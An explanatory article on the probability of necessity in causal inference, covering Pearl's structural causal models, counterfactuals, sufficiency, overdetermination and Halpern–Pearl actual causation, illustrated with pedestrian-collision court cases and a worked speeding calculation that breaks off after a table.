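# The probability of necessity: measuring whether one event caused another in a single case

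## Causes of a single event, and the models used to reason about them

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a particular cause, given that both happened. It applies to single cases, such as one patient's illness or one road collision, and epidemiologists also call it the probability of causation. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it within structural causal models, which are sets of equations describing how some things cause others. In *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding* (2001), the civil engineer Gary Davis used it to ask whether speeding had caused particular collisions between vehicles and pedestrians.

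One such collision happened on 12 January 2004 on the A98, an unlit country road in north-east Scotland. A school minibus stopped about 40 minutes after sunset to let off two sisters aged 13. One of them walked behind the bus, paused, took a step or two into the road and broke into a run. A car coming the other way hit her at about 50 mph and injured her severely. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) records the trial judge's findings. The driver was within the 60 mph speed limit but going too fast for the conditions, because a reasonable speed past a stationary school bus was between 30 and 40 mph. The girl was in view for about a second and a half, which was too short for the driver to react and avoid her. At a reasonable speed, the car would have arrived after she had crossed its path.

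Asking whether a driver's speed caused a particular collision is different from asking whether faster driving leads to more collisions. Researchers can study the general question by comparing many drivers or many roads, and a road authority needs the answer when it chooses a speed limit. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) distinguishes the two by time, since average effects are most useful for guiding future interventions, while attribution concerns an effect that has already occurred. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology* (2021) that the claimant in a lawsuit over a toxic substance must prove general causation, meaning that the exposure can injure people, and then specific causation, meaning that it injured the claimant.

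Speed can raise the risk of collisions in general and still make no difference to a particular one. In September 2021, a lorry driver in Newcastle approached a junction at around 35 mph, above the limit, and slowed to 11 or 12 mph for the turn. A seven-year-old girl ran into the road and the lorry went over her legs. According to Road Traffic Accident Law's summary of *Atkinson v Kennedy*, the judge held that the outcome would have been the same at a lower speed.

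The two questions also call for different ways of thinking. According to *A Case Controlled Study of Driving Speed and Crash Risk*, the Center for Transportation Studies' summary of one of Davis's projects, accident reconstruction treats a crash as an essentially deterministic event about which the investigator has incomplete information, whereas statistical studies treat each crash as random.

### The but-for test and the standard of proof

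Courts usually use the but-for test to decide whether a defendant's act caused a particular harm. The act is a but-for cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, a model instruction for US juries in employment cases, describes the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Its example is a car accident in which the defendant ran a red light and the plaintiff failed to signal a turn. Each failure may be a but-for cause, since a but-for cause need not be the sole or main cause.

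In the A98 collision, both the car's speed and the girl's run were but-for causes, but the courts still had to divide responsibility between her and the driver. The trial judge assigned 90% to the girl and the first appeal court assigned her 70%, although the facts were not in dispute. The UK Supreme Court called apportionment "somewhat rough and ready". It depends on blame as well as causation, so a probability of necessity of 0.7 would not mean that the driver bore 70% of the responsibility.

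The test has a well-known difficulty with cases where two forces were present and either alone would have been enough to cause the event. *Counterfactual Causation* (Bavli, 2018) describes how such cases have made legal standards of causation ambiguous.

Accident investigators use nearly the same idea. J. Baker's *Traffic Accident Investigation Manual* of 1975, which Davis quotes, defines a "causal factor" as anything that helped to bring a result about and "without which the result could not have occurred". Baker uses "the cause" only for the complete combination of factors that, if reproduced, would produce an identical accident. By these definitions, the speed of the car on the A98 was one causal factor, and the cause also included the parked bus and the girl's decision to run. Davis reads Baker's definitions as combining a deterministic view of accidents, in which the same circumstances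 always lead to the same crash, with a counterfactual notion of causation, in which a factor matters if the crash would not have happened without it.

Removing a circumstance means replacing it with another, and the answer can depend on which replacement is chosen. *Supreme Confusion* (2022) is an essay on the but-for test in US discrimination law, and this is its main criticism of the test. The A98 collision provides a numerical example. The trial judge found that the driver should have been doing no more than 40 mph for at least 100 metres before the bus. A car covers 100 metres in 4.47 seconds at 50 mph and in 5.59 seconds at 40 mph. On the judge's finding, the extra 1.12 seconds would have allowed the girl to escape. If the driver had instead slowed to 40 mph only when she came into view, with the car some 35 metres away, the gain would have been about 0.4 seconds. If he had driven at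 40 mph all the way from his starting point, he would not have been near the bus at that moment, and the collision would have been avoided for a reason that has little to do with the danger of speed. Litigants sometimes plead more than one alternative. In *Liam Swan v The Estate of Drew Docherty (Deceased) & Anor*, an insurer alleged that the other car would have cleared the path but for a driver's excessive speed "on approach and/or at the start of his reaction".

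A civil claimant does not have to prove any of this with certainty. Pearl starts from the common judicial standard that the claimant wins if and only if it is "more probable than not" that the defendant's action caused the damage. Expressed as a number, this is a probability above one half. English courts call the standard the balance of probabilities and apply it both to whether the driver breached a duty and to whether the breach caused the collision, as the High Court did in *Maina Kumari Rai v Advantage Insurance Company Limited (t/a Hastings Insurance)* (2026).

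*Rai* also shows how little evidence there may be. A car turning into a slip road at night struck a woman who was crossing it, and no physical evidence fixed the point of impact. Her side's expert estimated that she had been crossing for 2.18 to 4.0 seconds before impact, and the insurer's expert estimated 1.7 to 2.7 seconds. Both accepted that small changes in her assumed walking speed or position would materially alter the reconstructed sequence. The judge concluded that excessive precision would be unwarranted. That caution applies equally to a calculated probability, which can look more exact than the assumptions behind it. However, a probability can account for a range of walking speeds, whereas a single reconstruction must assume one.

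The legal question is therefore about the probability of a counterfactual. Given everything known about the crash, how probable is it that the collision would not have happened at the lower speed? To answer this, an investigator needs a way to revise beliefs about unknown facts and a way to work out what would have followed from a change.

### Conditional probability

The first of these is ordinary probability theory. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of both together divided by the probability of B:

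P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Bayes' rule follows by writing the numerator the other way round:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B)

Here P(A) is the prior, the probability of A before seeing the evidence B, and P(A | B) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. Suppose that 20% of drivers who brake in an emergency on some road are speeding, and that 60% of speeding drivers leave a skid mark longer than 20 metres, compared with 10% of other drivers. The proportion of emergency stops that involve both speeding and a long skid mark is then 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the proportion with a long skid mark is 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. A long skid mark therefore raises the probability of speeding from 0.2 to 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

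The 0.6 is the probability that the driver was speeding, not that speeding caused the collision. Even if the driver was over the limit, the collision may have been unavoidable at any legal speed. Conditional probabilities describe which facts tend to occur together, so the investigator also needs a model of how speed leads to a collision to work out what would have happened at another speed.

### Structural causal models

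A structural causal model, as Pearl defines it, contains two sets of variables. Background variables, written u, take their values from outside the model; a driver's reaction time might be one. Model variables take their values from equations inside it, with one equation for each:

vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

The symbol paᵢ stands for the "parents" of the variable, the other model variables that influence it directly. Each equation represents one mechanism, and the mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that changing one leaves the others unchanged. If no variable influences itself through a loop, the background values and the equations together determine the values of all the other variables.

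The model represents uncertainty with a probability distribution P(u) over the background variables. The probability that a model variable Y has the value y is the total probability of all the background states that lead to y.

An intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and keeps every other equation. The potential response Yₓ(u) is the value of Y that solves the altered equations for the same background state u. Pearl interprets the phrase "the value Y would have had, had X been x" as this quantity. The distribution over background states does not change, so P(Yₓ = y) is the total probability of the states in which Yₓ(u) equals y. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still builds on these definitions.

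A toy model of the A98 collision has three model variables: the car's speed over the last 100 metres, its arrival time (100 metres divided by the speed), and the collision, which occurs if the car arrives while the girl is in its path. The times when she enters and leaves that path are background variables. At 50 mph the car arrives after 4.47 seconds and hits her. Setting the speed to 40 mph delays the arrival to 5.59 seconds, by which time she has left the path, so the potential response is "no collision". If she had set off about 1.1 seconds later, the car would have passed in front of her at 50 mph and hit her at 40 mph. A potential response therefore depends on the background variables, and driving more slowly may be safer on average without being safer in every case.

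The toy model also assumes that the pedestrian sets off at the same moment whatever the car is doing, because her timing is part of the background. This is reasonable here, since the trial judge found that she either did not look to her left or failed to react sensibly to the car. For a pedestrian who watches the traffic and judges the gap, the model would need an arrow from the car's speed to the moment of stepping out.

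### Seeing that the sprinkler is on, and turning it on

Pearl's own illustration has five variables: the season (x₁), rain (x₂), a sprinkler (x₃), whether the pavement is wet (x₄) and whether it is slippery (x₅). The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement becomes slippery. The equations are:

- x₁ = u₁
- x₂ = f₂(x₁, u₂)
- x₃ = f₃(x₁, u₃)
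- x₄ = f₄(x₃, x₂, u₄)
- x₅ = f₅(x₄, u₅)

The background variables cover whatever the model leaves out. A leaking water pipe, for example, would belong to u₄.

If we see that the sprinkler is on, we can infer that the season is probably dry and that it has probably not rained. We cannot infer this if we turned the sprinkler on ourselves, because the season then no longer determines whether it runs. In the model, we represent turning it on by replacing the third equation with x₃ = on. This can change only the wetness and slipperiness of the pavement.

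Suppose half the year is dry and half is wet, with rain on 10% of dry-season days and 50% of wet-season days, so that it rains on 30% of days overall. The sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of wet-season days, regardless of whether it rains that day. Of the days when the sprinkler runs, 80% are in the dry season, so the probability of rain on those days is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If someone instead turns the sprinkler on by hand on a day chosen at random, the probability of rain stays at 0.30.

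When the background variables are independent of one another, the same contrast appears in the formula for the whole system. The joint probability of the five variables is a product:

P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₃ | x₁) P(x₄ | x₂, x₃) P(x₅ | x₄)

Turning the sprinkler on removes the factor P(x₃ | x₁) and sets x₃ = on wherever x₃ remains. The other factors stay the same, so an analyst who knows the causal diagram can estimate them from observation and predict the effect of the action without performing it.

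Pearl points out that the diagram and the conditional probabilities are generally not enough to answer a question about a single past event, such as whether pavement that is slippery now would be slippery if the sprinkler were off. The slipperiness is evidence about background conditions, perhaps a leaking pipe, and what it implies about the pavement with the sprinkler off depends on how the pipe enters the equation for wetness. The analyst needs the equations themselves, or at least some knowledge of their form.

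Pearl works through a version in which every equation is deterministic and only the season is unknown. The sprinkler is on and the ground is slippery. These observations are possible only in spring and summer, when the model has no rain. If the sprinkler had been off, nothing would have wetted the ground, so the probability that it would still have been slippery is zero. The running sprinkler was therefore a but-for cause of the slippery ground with probability one. This reasoning follows a general three-step procedure that also works when the background is much less certain.

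### Closest possible worlds and potential outcomes

Before the structural account, the philosopher David Lewis held that "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in all the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. But similarity is hard to define. The philosopher Kit Fine raised a well-known objection: it seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button there would have been a catastrophe, yet a world where the button jams looks far more like ours than a devastated one does. Lewis answered in 1979 with an ordered set of priorities for judging similarity, including the size of the "miracles" (violations of natural law) a world requires and how well its facts match ours. Pearl considers this somewhat circular, because the ranking relies on the causal knowledge it is supposed to explain. The structural account needs no ranking, because it replaces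 one equation to make the change and computes the consequences from the rest.

Lewis's account and the structural account often agree. On both, supposing that a car had been going slower does not imply that its driver left home later. Lewis supposes that a small miracle brings about the change, much as an intervention overrides one mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) attributes the remaining difference to two features of structural counterfactuals: an intervention always brings about the supposed condition, even if that condition already holds, and similarity between worlds plays no further part.

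Pearl acknowledges that the basic theory gives up some generality. It cannot handle an either-or supposition such as "if Bizet and Verdi were compatriots", which does not specify whether both would be French or both Italian. Road cases involve such suppositions too, since "if the car had been going at between 30 and 40 mph" covers many speeds. A later logic by Briggs, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts such a statement as true only if the result follows under every intervention that fits the description. The A98 statement is true by this rule in the toy model, because at 40 mph the car already arrives too late to hit the girl, and at lower speeds it arrives later still.

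Statisticians arrived at potential responses differently. In the model of Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, Yₓ(u) is the outcome that unit u, such as a person or a plot of land, would have under condition x. This quantity is a primitive in the model, so researchers must state their assumptions directly in terms of such outcomes. In a structural model, the quantity follows from the equations, and the assumptions are claims about mechanisms, which an engineer or a doctor may be better able to judge. The consistency condition, which is assumed in the Neyman–Rubin tradition, can therefore be proved as a theorem in a structural model. Under this condition, setting a cause to the value it already had leaves the outcome unchanged, so a car "set" to its actual 50 mph still hits the girl.

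Davis uses both approaches. Following Rubin, he defines two potential responses for each encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian: whether the vehicle struck the pedestrian, and whether it would have if drivers had strictly obeyed the speed limit. Nobody can observe the second response when the driver was speeding, so Davis derives its probability from equations for reaction and braking.

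## The definition of the probability of necessity, and what it leaves out

Let X be 1 if the suspected cause was present and 0 if it was absent, and let Y be 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Y₀ is the potential response with the cause set to absent, and Y₁ is the potential response with the cause set to present. Pearl defines the probability of necessity as

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

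If a driver was speeding and a collision happened, those facts go to the right of the bar, and the hypothetical that there would have been no collision without the speeding goes to the left. In each background state u, speeding either was a but-for cause of the collision or was not. PN is the total probability, given the facts, of the states in which it was.

Further evidence about the case, written e, also goes to the right of the bar:

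PN(e) = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1, e)

Suppose e is a skid mark starting 20 metres before the point of impact. The mark makes it less likely that the driver reacted late. This changes the probability that a slower car would have stopped in time, but not the hypothetical itself.

The answer depends on how the investigator describes the outcome. A slower car might still have hit the pedestrian, but gently enough for her to survive. Speeding would then be a but-for cause of her death but not of the collision. The answer can also depend on whether the description includes when the outcome occurs. In 1988, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished between the "excess fraction", which depends only on whether a disease occurs by a particular time, and the "etiological fraction", which also depends on when it occurs. Pearl's definition covers only whether the outcome occurs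 within a stated period. If an exposure brings a death forward by a year and the period is ten years, PN can be zero.

### Why PN differs from an average effect

An average causal effect compares how often the outcome would occur if everyone were exposed to the cause with how often it would occur if nobody were. PN concerns only the cases in which the cause and the outcome both occurred. Suppose that 1,000 pedestrians step out in front of cars, half of which are speeding, and that the encounters divide as follows:

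| What would happen | Speeding cars | Other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Collision whether or not the car is speeding | 10 | 10 |
| Collision only if the car is speeding | 15 | 15 |
| No collision either way | 475 | 475 |

Speeding cars hit 25 of 500 pedestrians (5%) and other cars hit 10 of 500 (2%), so on average speeding raises the risk by 3 percentage points. But 15 of the 25 pedestrians hit by speeding cars would have escaped if the driver had kept to the limit, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 15/25, or 0.6. The average effect is small because it includes 950 encounters that would have ended safely at either speed, which PN excludes because it applies only once a collision has happened.

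PN can even be 1 when the average effect is zero. In one of Pearl's examples, a gambler bets on heads while a fair coin is already in the air, and wins a dollar. Heads and tails each win half the time, so the choice of bet has no average effect. But because the bet on heads won, the coin must have landed heads, and a bet on tails would have lost, so PN is 1. If the bookmaker instead ignored the bet and paid out whenever the coin landed heads, the gambler would win just as often, but PN would be zero. An analyst could not tell the two games apart from records of bets and winnings alone, and would also need to know the payout rule.

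### From Good to Pearl

The counterfactual idea of a cause goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". John Stuart Mill distinguished necessary from sufficient causes in 1843. The statistician I. J. Good partly formalized the distinction in 1961 using conditional probabilities, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie did so in 1965 using logic.

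Good proposed conditioning on the state of the universe just before the cause occurred. Pearl objects that this can omit the fact that matters. If the coin lands after the gambler has placed the bet, that earlier state doesn't include the result, yet we hold the result fixed when we say that a bet on tails would have lost. Pearl also argues more generally that neither conditional probabilities nor ordinary logic can distinguish a stable mechanism from a passing association. Good returned to the subject in 1993 with a measure of causation intended for the philosophy of law. Pearl credits Good and Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, with drawing his attention to sufficiency as well as necessity.

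In 1989, Robins and Greenland gave PN a counterfactual definition under the name "probability of causation", although their model also allowed an individual's outcome to be a matter of chance. Pearl and Jin Tian explained in 2000 that Robins and Greenland started from counterfactuals and assumed that the analyst already had a joint probability distribution over actual and counterfactual events. Pearl had instead derived that distribution from a structural causal model in 1999.

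This also answered an objection from the statistician Philip Dawid. Giving Y₀ and Y₁ a joint probability may seem meaningless, because nobody can observe both in the same case. In a structural model, both depend on the same background state u, so their joint probability is the total probability of the states that produce both values. Because the pair still can't be observed, the result is only as reliable as the equations and the probabilities over background states.

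### Sufficiency and avoidance

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome in a case where both were absent:

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

In the table, 490 cars kept to the limit and hit nobody. Fifteen of them would have hit someone if they had been speeding, so PS is 15/490, or about 0.031. Pearl suggests that a policymaker could use PS to judge how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy people who have not yet encountered it. PS is high when the cause can readily produce the outcome, unlike PN, which is high when nothing else would have produced it.

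The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it:

PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0)

This applies to everyone, whatever happened to them. In the table it is 30/1,000, or 0.03. Writing x and y for the presence of the cause and the outcome, and x′ and y′ for their absence, Pearl proves that

PNS = P(x, y) PN + P(x′, y′) PS

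The equation holds because anyone whose outcome depends on the cause in this way belongs to one of two groups: people with both the cause and the outcome, whom PN covers, and people with neither, whom PS covers. The equation adds the two groups' contributions. In the table, these are 0.025 × 0.6 and 0.49 × 15/490, each equal to 0.015, for a total of 0.03. The equation requires no assumption about confounding, but an analyst cannot use it to work out PN from PNS alone.

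The probability of avoidance is the probability that an outcome that occurred would have been prevented by removing the cause, whether or not the cause was actually present:

Probability of avoidance = P(Y₀ = 0 | Y = 1)

Pearl calls this the probability of disablement. Keeping to the limit would have prevented 15 of the 35 collisions in the table, so the probability is about 0.43. It is lower than PN because ten of the collisions involved cars that were already keeping to the limit. In general, the probability of disablement is PN multiplied by the probability that the cause was present, given the outcome.

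The difference matters when nobody knows whether the driver was speeding. Davis calculates what would have happened if each car had been travelling at the speed limit, whatever its actual speed. He calls the result a probability of necessity, but strictly it is a probability of avoidance. Suppose a driver was speeding with probability 0.7, given the evidence, and PN is 0.6 if he was. The probability of avoidance is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, even though he was probably speeding and the speeding, if it occurred, was probably a but-for cause.

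### The match and the oxygen

A fire breaks out after someone strikes a match. The fire needed both the match and the oxygen in the room, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1 for each. Yet most people would name the match as the cause. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, argues that this is because the match and the oxygen differ in their probability of sufficiency (PS).

Suppose that oxygen is present with probability 0.99, that someone strikes a match with probability 0.001, that these events are independent, and that a fire starts if and only if both occur. In a case with no match and no fire, striking a match would start a fire if oxygen is present, so PS for the match is 0.99. In a case with no oxygen and no fire, adding oxygen would start a fire only if someone has struck a match, so PS for the oxygen is 0.001.

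PN can even be higher for the oxygen than for the match. If there was a 2% chance that a stray spark would have started the fire without the match, PN for the match falls to 0.98, while PN for the oxygen remains 1.

Pearl also uses the example to distinguish PS from an average causal effect. He supposes that two independent fair coins determine whether there is oxygen and whether there is a match, so striking a match causes a fire half the time. He gives PS as 1/3, but by his definition it is 1/2, the same as the average effect. PS assumes we know that there was no match and no fire, which leaves two equally likely combinations, and oxygen is present in one of them. If we know only that there was no fire, three combinations remain, and oxygen is present without a match in one of them, which gives 1/3. Pearl had called this quantity the "probability of enablement" in 1999.

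His next variation does separate them. One coin now determines whether oxygen and a match are both present or both absent. Striking a match at random would still cause a fire half the time. But when there is no match, there is no oxygen either, so adding a match would not start a fire, and PS is zero.

The preference for the match also depends on the setting. Halpern (2018) remarks in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that oxygen levels might well be relevant in a study of fires on Mount Everest. If oxygen were rare and flames were common, PS would favour the oxygen. Pearl believes that courts should give some weight to sufficiency, though he does not say how much. He reasons that a person who strikes a match should expect oxygen to be present, whereas nobody expects a person who supplies oxygen to foresee the match.

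### A shot from 1,000 metres

A marksman aims at someone 1,000 metres away, fires and kills them. Most shots from that distance miss, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is low. In Pearl's view, the fact that this shot hit should carry decisive weight in judging the shooter.

He proves that, in general, adding a random factor that can block the outcome leaves PN unchanged if the factor is independent of the cause and of both potential responses. Since the outcome occurred, we know the factor did not block it, and because the factor is independent, knowing this does not change the probability that the outcome would have occurred without the cause.

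In the road example, suppose that every pedestrian has a 30% chance of jumping clear at the last moment, whatever the car's speed. Speeding cars then hit an average of 17.5 pedestrians instead of 25, and the number of those hit who would have escaped at the speed limit falls from 15 to 10.5, so PN is still 0.6. Similarly, Pearl proves that PS does not change when the analyst adds an independent alternative cause.

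The result about PN applies only to a factor that would block the outcome whatever had caused it. A miss is not such a factor, because it prevents only a death from the bullet. If nothing else could have killed the victim, this makes no difference, and PN is 1 however good the marksman is. But suppose the shot had a 1% chance of hitting, and there was an independent 1% chance that the victim would have died at that time from another cause. Then PN given only the shot and the death is 0.0099/0.0199, or about 0.50. If a post-mortem then finds that the bullet inflicted a fatal wound, PN rises to 0.99, because the evidence e removes the uncertainty about whether the shot hit and leaves only the small chance of death from another cause.

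### Two riflemen

Pearl's firing squad has two riflemen, A and B, and a captain who signals if a court orders the execution. The probability of an order is 1/2. Both riflemen obey the signal and never miss, and the prisoner will not die from any other cause.

Suppose A fires and the prisoner dies. The court must have given the order, so B fired too. If A had not fired, B's shot would still have killed the prisoner, so PN for A's shot is zero. PN for B's shot is zero for the same reason.

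Now suppose that A does not fire and the prisoner lives, so the court did not give the order. If A had fired anyway, the prisoner would have died, so PS is 1. The equation for PNS gives 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. This is correct, because A's shot makes a difference only when there is no order.

Philosophers call a case like this overdetermination. The death still had a but-for cause. Without the captain's signal, neither rifleman would have fired, so PN for the signal is 1. PN for the two shots taken together is also 1. PN is 0 only when we remove one shot and leave the other in place.

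The same thing can happen in a road collision. A driver may be both speeding and distracted, when either alone would have kept the car from stopping in time. PN is then zero for each factor, so an investigator who tests them separately would find no cause, even though an attentive driver at the speed limit would have stopped. Another reason not to read PN values as shares of responsibility is that they add up to two for the match and the oxygen, and to zero for the riflemen.

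Imperfect aim changes the result only slightly. If each rifleman hits independently 90% of the time, the prisoner dies in 99% of executions. A hits and B misses in 9% of all executions, so PN for A's shot is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.09. If a post-mortem shows that B missed, PN becomes 1.

### When a backup cause stood ready

In a case of preemption, one potential cause produces the outcome before a backup can. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) gives an example with characters from *The Godfather*. Corleone orders Sonny to kill a police chief, and Barzini independently orders Turk to do the same. Sonny arrives first and kills the chief. Turk arrives too late and never shoots, but he would have killed the chief if Sonny had not been there.

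Corleone's order plainly caused the death and Barzini's did not, but PN is zero for both. Turk would have killed the chief without Corleone's order, and Sonny would have killed him without Barzini's. Hitchcock (2021) writes in *Pearl on Actual Causation* that the but-for test has been known to fail in such cases since at least 1925.

More evidence does not solve the problem. Ballistic tests might prove that the bullet came from Sonny's gun, but Turk would still have been on his way. Pearl makes the same point with a traveller in the desert. One enemy poisons the traveller's canteen, and another, unaware of this, shoots a hole in it. If the traveller dies of thirst, PN for the shot is zero, because without it the traveller would have died from the poison, even though the shooter is the natural choice as the cause.

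PN does not capture the difference because it depends only on how the outcome responds to the cause, not on what happens in between. Pearl's simplest illustration is a lamp with two switches. Either switch turns on the lamp, but turning on switch 1 also disconnects switch 2. When both are on, only switch 1 supplies current. PN and PS are still the same for both switches, because the lamp responds to each in the same way.

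Pearl tried to repair this by adding evidence to PS. He imagined a case where the cause and the outcome are both absent, but introducing the cause would produce the evidence actually found. If the traveller's body shows dehydration, this version of PS is close to 1 for the shooter and zero for the poisoner. If the body contains cyanide, the results are reversed. These answers match intuition, but Pearl left open whether the method would work in general.

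### Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause

Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern took a different approach in 2001 and revised it in 2005. They kept the but-for test but allowed the analyst to apply it while holding other parts of the situation fixed. In outline, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome Y if:

- X and Y both happened.
- The analyst can hold some other variables at chosen values so that, with these fixed, Y would not have happened without X.
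- With X present and any of those variables held at the chosen values, Y would still have happened. This must remain true if the analyst returns any variables on the path from X to Y to their actual values.

A further condition removes irrelevant details from the cause. Without it, as Halpern notes, "dropping a match and sneezing" could count as the cause of a forest fire.

To test Corleone's order, the analyst holds fixed that Turk did not shoot. Without the order, Sonny would not have shot either, and the chief would have lived, so the order is an actual cause. Barzini's order makes a difference only if the analyst supposes that Sonny did not shoot. It would then lead to the death, but only through a shot by Turk. Turk did not in fact shoot, and if the analyst returns this variable to its actual value, the chief lives. The third condition therefore fails, and Barzini's order is not an actual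 cause.

The definition also covers the firing squad. If B had held fire, the prisoner would have died only if A shot, so A's shot is an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's. Here the analyst has to suppose that one shooter held fire when both in fact shot, whereas in the example with Turk, Turk really did not shoot.

These answers require a more detailed model than PN does. If the model contains only the two orders and the death, Corleone and Barzini have identical roles, and both orders count as causes. Distinguishing them requires a variable for who shot. Halpern compares this to evidence in court, where a lawyer might point to the side on which the bullet entered to show that one person's bullet killed the victim and another's did not.

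Even a detailed model may not be enough to match people's judgments about causes. Halpern discusses an assassin who decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard who adds an antidote anyway. The antidote made no difference to the victim's survival, but it would have if the assassin had used the poison, so the definition counts it as a cause. The equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could have started. Most people accept both the lightning and the match as causes of the fire, but don't accept the antidote as a cause of survival.

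Halpern and Hitchcock therefore added a ranking of how normal different situations are. The analyst may not rely on a hypothetical situation that is less normal than the real one, or that cannot be compared with it. The ranking can reflect how often things happen, moral rules and conventions. Halpern acknowledges that this gives the analyst much freedom, because the analyst can reject any proposed cause by choosing a suitable ranking.

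Extra variables can also change the answer. In one of Hitchcock's examples, Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy blocks it. In a simple model, her throw is not a cause of the window staying intact. If the model also includes a variable for the rock being in flight, the analyst can hold the rock in flight while removing the throw. Without a throw to respond to, Billy doesn't block the rock and the window breaks, so the throw now counts as a cause of the window staying intact. Hitchcock concludes that neither Pearl's definitions nor any later one matches every judgment about actual causes, and that the concept may be partly subjective.

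Halpern and Pearl's definition gives a yes-or-no answer when the model and the background state are known. If either is uncertain, Halpern suggests assigning probabilities to the possibilities and calculating the probability that one event was a cause of another. The model's equations are still deterministic. Fenton-Glynn has proposed extending the definition to causes that only change the chance of an effect.

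Halpern and Hana Chockler also defined an event's "degree of responsibility" as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. Each rifleman scores 1/2, because one change (the other rifleman not firing) is enough. In an 11–0 election, each voter scores 1/6. These numbers measure how far an event was from being a but-for cause and are not probabilities.

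### Why the but-for question still matters

An engineer deciding on a speed limit has good reason to prefer the but-for question. Davis explains that engineers usually favour a limit close to the speed that 85% of vehicles do not exceed. If drivers on a street regularly exceed the posted limit, this practice can support raising it. One measure of the harm their speeding does to other people is the number of pedestrian collisions that would not have happened if everyone had obeyed the existing limit. An engineer can estimate this number by adding up the probability that each collision would have been avoided. Three collisions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give an expected 1.5 avoided collisions.

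A case with a backup cause should count as zero in this calculation. If a second car would have hit the same pedestrian moments later, slowing the first car would not have saved her from being hit. The first car may still be the actual cause of her injury, but counting her case would overstate the benefit of the speed limit. The sum also assumes that enforcing the limit would not cause new collisions. Davis considers this plausible if drivers who already obey the limit do not speed up.

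Courts have a different reason to use PN. In many lawsuits, the parties agree on what the defendant did and what injury followed, but dispute whether the injury would have happened anyway, as in the Newcastle lorry case. PN is the probability that it would not have, and a court can use it without choosing a definition of actual causation or deciding which hypothetical situations are normal.

Every but-for cause is also an actual cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition without the ranking of normality, because the definition reduces to the but-for test when the analyst holds no other variables fixed. Within a given model, the probability that speeding was an actual cause is therefore at least as high as PN. A PN of 0.8 shows that speeding was probably an actual cause, but a PN of zero does not show that it wasn't one. A court would then need to look for a backup cause or a second sufficient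 cause.

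## Calculating the probability in three steps

An investigator who knows the equations governing a collision can calculate the probability of necessity (PN) without knowing exactly what happened. Pearl gives a three-step procedure that works for any structural causal model:

1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background states.
2. Action: replace the equation for the cause with the hypothetical value, and keep every other equation.
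3. Prediction: solve the altered equations in each background state, and add up the updated probabilities of the states in which the outcome no longer occurs.

"Abduction" is a philosophical term for reasoning from an observation back to what would explain it. In Pearl's description, the first step explains the past, the second bends the course of history as little as possible, and the third predicts the future from there. As a formula:

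PN = Σᵤ 1[Y₀(u) = 0] × P(u | x, y, e)

The sum runs over all background states u. The term 1[Y₀(u) = 0] equals 1 if the outcome would not occur in state u with the cause set to absent, and 0 if it would. The second term is the probability of state u given x and y (the cause and the outcome both occurred) and any further evidence e.

The steps have to come in this order because the hypothetical contradicts the evidence. A car cannot have been travelling at both 20 and 15 metres per second, so we cannot learn anything by conditioning on both speeds. We first use the actual speed to learn about the background, then discard that speed but keep what we have learned.

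### Eight possible collisions

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian while travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a road with a limit of 15 m/s (54 km/h). The driver noticed the pedestrian at a distance of x metres, reacted after t seconds and then braked at a = 7.5 m/s². A car with initial speed v covers vt metres before the brakes act and v²/(2a) metres while braking. If the pedestrian stays in the same place, the car hits them when

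x < vt + v²/(2a)

The investigator doesn't know whether the reaction time was 1 or 2 seconds, or whether the distance was 20, 32, 44 or 56 metres. All eight combinations are equally likely before taking the collision into account.

At 20 m/s, the car needs 46.7 metres to stop if the driver reacts in 1 second, and 66.7 metres if the driver takes 2 seconds. At 15 m/s, those distances are 30 and 45 metres. If the driver has begun to brake before the impact, the car's speed when it hits the pedestrian is √(v² − 2a(x − vt)).

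| Reaction time | Distance | Impact speed from 20 m/s | Impact speed from 15 m/s | Was speeding a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 m | 20.0 m/s | 12.2 m/s | No |
| 1 s | 32 m | 14.8 m/s | No collision | Yes |
| 1 s | 44 m | 6.3 m/s | No collision | Yes |
| 1 s | 56 m | No collision | No collision | Does not apply |
| 2 s | 20 m | 20.0 m/s | 15.0 m/s | No |
| 2 s | 32 m | 20.0 m/s | 14.0 m/s | No |
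| 2 s | 44 m | 18.4 m/s | 3.9 m/s | No |
| 2 s | 56 m | 12.6 m/s | No collision | Yes |

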